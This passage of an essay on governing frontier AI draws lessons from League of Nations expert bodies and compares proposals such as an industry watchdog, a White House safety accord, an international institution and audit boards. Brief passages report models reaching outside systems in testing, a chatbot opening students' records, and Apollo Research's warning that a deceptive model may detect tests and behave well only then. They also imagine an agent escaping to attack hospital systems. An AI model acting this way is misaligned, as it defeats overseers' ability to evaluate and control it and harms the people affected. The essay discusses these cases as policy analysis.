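Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that Trump had not yet seen it. The new body would report to the SEC. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations.

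That link also means *Trump v. Slaughter* could affect the plan. The law firm Buchalter (2026) includes the SEC among the agencies the ruling may affect. If it does, the President could dismiss at any time the SEC commissioners who would supervise the AI body. The body's own experts might keep their posts, but their authority would come from those commissioners.

Industry funding is the more familiar worry. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare it to the funding of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA tries to limit this risk by having more public members than industry members on its board, though public members can have conflicts of interest too. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, the three writers propose that money from outside the industry pay for deciding what counts as safe, while the companies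 pay for shared testing tools.

They also warn that a body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies. They doubt it would be widely accepted, because allied governments may not want an American industry-funded body to set international standards, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.

Some conservatives dislike private regulators such as FINRA. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports the AI plan but notes that the newspaper had called for abolishing FINRA a year earlier because it was a private body using government powers without answering to voters. The White House also sent mixed signals. A machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* describes the administration's proposals to Congress as promoting innovation "without new regulatory bodies".

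### The White House accord

In September the administration chose a lighter approach. On the 29th, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use.
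2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord followed several incidents in which models had reached outside systems during testing. It created no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories left open the possibility of Congress or regulators eventually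 turning the measures into law.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what the six companies agreed to and names SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
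| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will presumably check. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls these "minimum internal standards". If each company writes its own, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a very low standard.

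Financial auditors face a similar conflict of interest, since the companies they audit hire and pay them. But laws and professional regulators set the rules for financial audits, and auditors who ignore them can face penalties. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, although Avani Desai would profit from stricter rules on who may do AI audits because her firm sells accredited AI assessments.

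The accord has some advantages over the alternatives. Six competing companies agreed to it within one autumn, and a court is unlikely to strike down a promise to hire an auditor. A board committee that takes an auditor's warning seriously can also delay a model faster than a regulator could. But the company can ignore the auditor without breaking any law, and the accord gives the task force no power to punish it.

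### A call for an international institution

A week before the accord, Norway and Finland published a statement asking for more. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text, dated 21 September, which contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
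2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing arrangements and explore creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

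The wording is cautious. The signatories asked companies for "mandatory" testing, although only governments can make testing compulsory. They asked UN members to "explore" an institution, without saying who would run or fund it, or whether it could inspect a company without permission from the company's government.

The first signatories came from 20 countries. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries, possibly because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed.

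The United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, did not sign the statement, and neither did Britain, France, India or Japan. The signatories can regulate what companies sell in their own countries, as the European Commission already has the power to do. But they cannot give an international inspector access to a laboratory in California or Beijing. The signatories left the statement open for other leaders to join. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

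## Which lessons carry over to AI oversight

If governments create the institution that Norway and Finland proposed, many of its members will probably have worked for the companies they supervise, and some governments will refuse to let them in. The League's experts knew both problems well. Their experience helps only where AI resembles drugs, loans or bombers in the ways that determined whether the League's efforts succeeded.

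| Interwar case | What gave experts influence | Where capture came from | How governments defended sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug control | Treaty duties on exporters | Opium revenue, then shared careers in China | Set their own medical needs |
| Health | Useful data and standards | Funders' choice of subjects and staff | Resisted advice on social policy |
| Loans | Control of the borrowed money | Bankers' shared beliefs | Refused loans they could do without |
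| Depression finance | Reports and statistics | Shared faith in gold | Ignored the advice |
| Mandates | Public questioning | Former colonial officials | Refused visits and hearings |
| Labour | Votes for unions and employers | Government control of unions | Left ratification to parliaments |
| Disarmament | Advice | Officers under orders, national loyalty | Took the work back |

### Authority

The League's experts could compel a government only when someone controlled something the government needed and had agreed in advance to withhold it. Exporting countries could withhold morphine, and Alfred Zimmerman could withhold Austria's loan. Experts without such leverage could publish and ask questions, but governments took their advice only when it suited them.

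The Health Organisation fits this pattern worst. It had almost nothing to withhold, yet ports reported their own outbreaks to it because they gained more from the service than they lost by taking part.

Both kinds of authority are possible for AI. Control over access to a large market gives a regulator strong leverage, but it needs enough staff to use it. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose developers release twenty models a year and each test takes one team six weeks. A single team working 48 weeks a year could test eight models, and the other twelve would be released without a completed test.

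The Health Organisation's approach might work for accidents. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), an AI auditor, describes auditing a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it and kept no official record, so nobody running a similar chatbot could learn from the failure. Like port officials, AI companies would like to hide their own failures and hear about everyone else's. But a company may gain when a rival fails to learn of a flaw, whereas a port could catch cholera from its neighbour. August therefore wants a legal deadline for reporting incidents.

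### Capture

Capture usually came through the experts' careers and training, so rules against instructing or dismissing them did little to prevent it. Former governors sympathized with colonial officials, and central bankers believed in the gold standard, without being ordered to. Disarmament is the clearest exception, because governments openly gave some of the experts orders and disbanded the more independent committee.

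The usual pattern probably applies even more strongly to AI. An opinion article in Fortune (2026), supporting a bill on independent verification, observes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. A board that understands the newest models will therefore include many people who have worked for those companies or hope to. Disclosure rules can reveal who owns stock, but they are much less likely to reveal an assumption that everyone on the board holds, such as that a delay would only help a less careful competitor. That belief may be correct, but the belief in gold might have been too, and the League's experts needed dissenters to test it. Publishing minority opinions is an easy precaution that an AI board could copy.

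Legal independence can also fail because the people a board relies on are free to leave. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023 (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the right to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff and investors.

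Anthropic, which became a publicly traded company in November 2026, has an independent trust that can appoint a majority of its directors. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the trust innovative but complain that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override it. The short terms may matter least, because the ILO's experts also had one-year mandates and still criticized governments freely. But those experts reported to a conference where trade unionists could notice if they went easy on a government, and outsiders have no comparable view of the trust.

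### Sovereignty

Powerful governments usually got their way when a League body threatened their security or their empires, while weaker ones accepted supervision if they needed help badly enough. The ILO fits this pattern least well, because France lost its court case over farm labour and remained a member. However, the ruling only let the ILO propose conventions, which France could still decline to ratify.

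The United States voted against appointing the members of a UN panel that can only write reports. The interwar powers usually had much stronger grounds for objecting. The vote suggests that an AI body should expect a sovereignty objection however modest its powers are, so it may gain little by giving up powers to avoid one.

Smaller states may have more to gain. China used League experts to build a quarantine service and get foreign doctors out of its ports. Komaitis (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. A government that cannot test a model has to trust the company that built it or an assessment made in another country. International help with testing could therefore give such a government more control over its own decisions.

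### Where AI is different

Private companies build frontier models, whereas governments held the dangerous nuclear technologies of the 1950s. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, lists this among the popular objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. The objection is weaker for the drug precedent, since private factories made much of the morphine under government licence. A treaty between governments can work if they control their companies, and the American government showed in June 2026 that it could make Anthropic withdraw two models. But an article in Just Security points out that the same government had come to depend on a company it was openly at odds with. A government could replace a morphine factory much more easily.

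Outside evaluators depend on companies, which makes them look more like the Mandates Commission than the Opium Board. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and others signed an open letter, listed on Transluce's *Governance* page, asking every frontier company to embed independent evaluators. Embedded evaluators would see more than visitors do. But as long as the company chooses them and can dismiss them, there is reason to ask, as Aswad (2026) does in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, whether such evaluations amount to meaningful oversight.

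Even full access may not be enough. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests models, warns that a model capable of deception may recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding it. League inspectors did not have this problem with morphine, which does not change when it is tested, although colonial officials could prepare for a hearing.

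AI also changes faster than treaties do. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a former White House staff member, suggests that a new government safety standard could become irrelevant within months. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, 2020). Interwar governments partly solved this problem by letting the Health Committee decide whether a new drug was addictive and letting the air navigation commission change its technical rules by majority vote. An AI treaty could similarly require testing and leave experts to update the tests. Governments would probably let experts change methods of measurement long before they let them change limits on what companies may build.

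It is harder to say what the experts should measure. A kilogram of morphine is the same in Geneva and Tokyo, but the danger of a model depends on its tools, its safeguards and who is using it. But Röhrlich notes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disputes about the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work, even though people now imagine that line as clear, and states had to negotiate it. They could negotiate thresholds for AI too, though they would have less physical evidence to argue from.

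Rivalry between governments is the most serious difficulty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has so many civilian uses. But a government that expects AI to decide the next war will treat a limit on training as a disarmament proposal. According to one study in the review, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI.

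Some AI problems resemble epidemics, such as an AI helping a terrorist with a biological weapon, or an AI agent escaping from a test and breaking into hospital computer systems. Rival governments gain little from such incidents, so they could share warnings about them while continuing to compete. Sharing the technical fixes would be harder, because explaining a complex safeguard can expose how the system behind it works.

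### An estimates system for AI

The 1931 drug convention offers an unusually specific design to copy. In an AI version, developers would declare their planned training runs each year, and a board would make estimates for those that declared nothing. The board would count compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and exporters would stop selling chips to anyone who exceeded their declared or estimated amount.

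The declarations would need a law in each country requiring developers to report, and an agreed definition of a training run so that nobody could split one large run into several small ones. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and Developer A plans to run 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. It declares 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

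The scheme already has a problem here that the drug system did not, because a developer can nearly always use more compute. A very high morphine estimate looks suspicious because a country's patients can use only so much. The board can learn from a declaration what the developer intends to do, but it has no independent measure of need to show that the figure is excessive. Any ceiling would therefore be a political choice, like Lord Esher's ratios for armies.

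Developer B declares nothing, so the board has to estimate B's total, which requires sales records from chipmakers and perhaps data on electricity use. The records show that B bought 50,000 chips, which could perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, twice A's declared total. But if B uses nine-tenths of its chips to serve customers, only about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations are left for training. The board's estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten even if it counted the chips in the records correctly. It would also miss any chips that B had smuggled in or rented abroad.

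To detect an excess, the board would have to compare what developers did with what they declared. Drug officials compared the seller's returns with the buyer's, and the board could check chip deliveries in a similar way, but sales records would not show how long a run lasted. If A kept its 100,000 chips running for 200 days, it would perform about 6.9 × 10²⁶ operations, more than double its declaration, without buying any more chips. The board would need meters or inspectors in data centres to detect this. One study in Hatz's review argues that such verification could be manageable if it concentrated on hardware and governments developed the methods early. Another warns that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

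Reporting would also have to be faster. With quarterly returns like the drug system's, the board might not hear until late April about a 90-day run that began on 1 January.

The embargo would probably fail even with perfect information. Patients use up morphine, so a country that loses its supply soon feels the effects, but chips last for years, and a developer under embargo could keep using the ones it had. Once it had trained a model, it could also copy the weights (the numbers that make up the model) as often as it liked.

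An embargo also needs willing exporters. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that American, Japanese and Dutch controls were already restricting China's access to some AI chips and chipmaking equipment, so a few countries can limit supply. But those controls targeted a rival, and an impartial scheme would sometimes require the United States to cut off an American company's chip supply, including chips sold at home. If the rules applied only to foreigners, other countries would see them much as most delegates in 1931 saw the plan to divide drug production among the existing manufacturers.

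Falling training costs would also steadily weaken the scheme. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four, so the board would have far more developers to watch.

The reporting half of the design is much more promising than the embargo. Officials who ran both drug treaties came to value the trade statistics more than the later limits, and governments would at least learn from a register of chips and large training runs who could build what. August similarly proposes that developers register frontier models before deployment and that independent audits cover the environments where companies test unreleased models.

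### Nuclear inspectors and climate scientists

Altman suggested a different precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to the US Senate in May 2023. The agency dates from 1957 and sends inspectors to check that countries are not secretly building nuclear weapons. Its board has 35 member governments, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the other 22 are elected. If the board thinks a country is breaking the rules, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, but it cannot impose a penalty itself.

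The agency can send inspectors, which is a major advantage over the League, which relied on reports. Wasil and colleagues contrast the agency's inspections with the biological weapons treaty, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union joined that treaty but ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. But inspectors also need informants. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the agency's inspections followed. An AI inspectorate would likewise need to hear from employees who could lose their jobs for talking, so it should not repeat the Mandates Commission's mistake of rejecting anonymous petitions.

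Hatz finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, because software is hard to track and countries disagree about the danger. The IAEA's history also gives little reason to expect quick results. States took more than a decade after the Second World War to create it, and Röhrlich concludes that they adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

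The UN's climate panel is a better model for agreeing on evidence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested adapting it for AI by pairing a council of 40 states with a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups. The ILO similarly had experts examine governments' reports before delegates discussed them. The UN's AI panel consists of individual experts and has no such council, so it can be blunter but is easier to ignore. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* objects that neither the panel's report nor its founding documents show how it will stay independent of industry or states.

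Climate scientists can also measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission. The evidence about unreleased AI models belongs to the companies, and no arrangement of committees can give overseers the same independent access.

### Accountants

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks accounting is the best model for AI oversight (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he expects any American AI agency to answer to the President. He argues that companies already have much of what they need, including published safety frameworks, internal reviews and outside testers, but they lack a common written standard and auditors who check whether each company has met it.

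In 1973 the accounting profession set up an international committee in London to write standards. Gadinis says it was a club for its first quarter-century. The SEC, the American securities regulator, then refused to recognize the committee's rules unless it changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. The new board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards.

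This design is probably the best existing protection against industry capture. The board's members are better protected than the Opium Board's unpaid experts were, and governments have a say in their selection. The design also lets a standard spread without a treaty.

The strongest reply comes from Gadinis's own history, in which the accountants reformed their club because a public regulator withheld something they wanted. An AI standards board would need similar pressure, and in the United States that pressure would have to come from agencies that Gadinis says the President controls. The accountants' reform also came twenty-eight years after the club was founded, while AI companies release new models every few months.

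AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should not choose the auditors who certify them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. Insurers would then have good reason to be strict about ordinary accidents, but the incentive would be weaker for a catastrophe that cost more than any insurer could pay.

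### One overseer or many

Cihon and colleagues set out the main arguments for a central AI body. One organization can build up expertise, avoid duplicated work and save smaller countries from sending delegates to dozens of meetings. It can also stop separate bodies from working against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer, for example, encouraged the use of chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this.

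Their arguments against a central body are about as strong. It is slow to create, gives lobbyists a single target and can discredit the whole idea if it fails. It also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The drafters of the 2015 Paris climate agreement imposed few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later left. The League made a similar trade in its disarmament talks when government delegates replaced the independent experts.

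Konstantinos Komaitis, who writes on internet governance, would start with many smaller centres of expertise. He points out that no single authority runs the internet. After a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, a coordination centre opened in the United States, but it did not become a world cybersecurity agency. Other networks and countries formed their own response teams, and in 1990 a forum began to connect them.

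Komaitis wants AI testing institutes to grow in the same way, using common methods so that researchers in Nairobi and London can compare results. A tester in Nairobi might also notice problems with local languages that one in California would miss. The institutes would be useful even if governments never agreed on anything larger, and one company or country would find it hard to capture them.

However, the internet's response teams were protecting networks they could already examine. AI institutes would be testing other people's models, and twenty institutes without a right of access are not much stronger than one. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. A forum post, *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, argues that evaluations make sense only alongside binding rules, and that they divert effort from passing such rules. The claim about diverted effort is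 doubtful, since legislators need evidence that a problem exists. The claim that evaluations need binding rules is more persuasive, and Komaitis's network would need at least a few governments with large markets to require developers to give it access.

No institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an American regulator. It would therefore also be risky to give one new central body the whole job before anyone has shown that it can be done. National institutes could start now, while a small international office collected incident reports and compared the institutes' methods.

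### Boards that companies create

In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Suzanne Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board to consider what effective AI oversight would require. Meta launched the board in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A company can similarly restrict itself before it is tempted. According to Yoshino and Lemos, who also sit on the board, Nossel has criticized Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models because no mechanism enforces them and they do not recognize users' rights.

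Yoshino and Lemos would like AI companies to create boards whose funding the companies could not take back. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for cause. They would come from around the world and publish reasons for their decisions, and some of those decisions would bind the company. These rules would give members better protection than almost any of the League's experts had.

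The Oversight Board has made more than 200 decisions, and its rulings on whether to remove or restore a post bind Meta. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of them at least in part. But restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas AI companies earn back much of the cost of training a model in the first few months after release. Meta's compliance is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would keep a promise to obey a board that delayed a release by three months.

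A board that hears selected cases may also miss most of what a company does, a problem raised in a Lawfare discussion with Yoshino. Another article in Just Security proposes supplementing such boards with academic laboratories, campaign groups and councils of users. That would make failures harder to hide, though a company could still ignore all of these bodies.

### Seats for the public

Mackenzie Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that any legitimate system must be representative, transparent and accountable, and that the present one is none of these. Austin cites polls in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Meanwhile, a few executives and officials were making the decisions in private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also setting up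 their own safety body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the private supervisor of American brokers. Austin points out that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it.

The strongest objection to reserving seats for the public on a new AI body is that elected officials already represent the public, and have a better claim to do so than anyone the body might appoint. The ILO's experience partly supports this, because most workers had no part in choosing its workers' delegates. The public's seats on an AI body could easily go to the best-funded campaign groups.

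Elections are a weak check on a single subject. Someone who votes for a President because of taxes or immigration has not approved that President's views on model testing. Choosing members of the public by lot would avoid favouring organized groups, but those chosen would depend heavily on experts to explain the questions. Transparency is easier to achieve because it does not require anyone to decide who represents the public. The Mandates Commission heard from almost nobody in the territories it supervised, but critics of empire could still use its published minutes.

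### Arguing from seven cases

These seven cases are not a random sample. Historians have written most about the League's larger and more controversial bodies, and many of the smaller ones may have done useful work without disputes over capture or sovereignty. Former officials wrote much of the evidence about the famous bodies and tended to remember their own organizations as successes.

The cases are also less independent than they look. Most of the bodies reported to the same Council and drew on the same Secretariat. Arthur Salter helped shape both the loans and the League's economic committees, and Malcolm Delevingne worked on both the ILO and drug control. The same war interrupted all of them. If seven bodies failed to restrain a great power in the 1930s, their failures may reflect the conditions of that decade rather than provide seven independent pieces of evidence about expert bodies.

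This problem is worse for nuclear comparisons. Hatz reports that scholars of the first attempts to control the atomic bomb acknowledge that they have only one case and can't rerun history to see what a different policy would have done. She still defends such comparisons because they can warn people about designs that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Neither use requires AI to closely resemble uranium. Röhrlich similarly thinks that history can offer lessons but no blueprints.

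With seven cases and many features, one could find a precedent for almost any AI policy. A lesson is more trustworthy if we can trace how it worked step by step and also find it outside the League. The link between authority and leverage meets both conditions, since the accounting club reformed itself when the SEC withheld recognition. The claim that short terms need not make experts timid rests mainly on the ILO, and one well-documented case of an AI evaluator losing a post after a critical report would put it in doubt.
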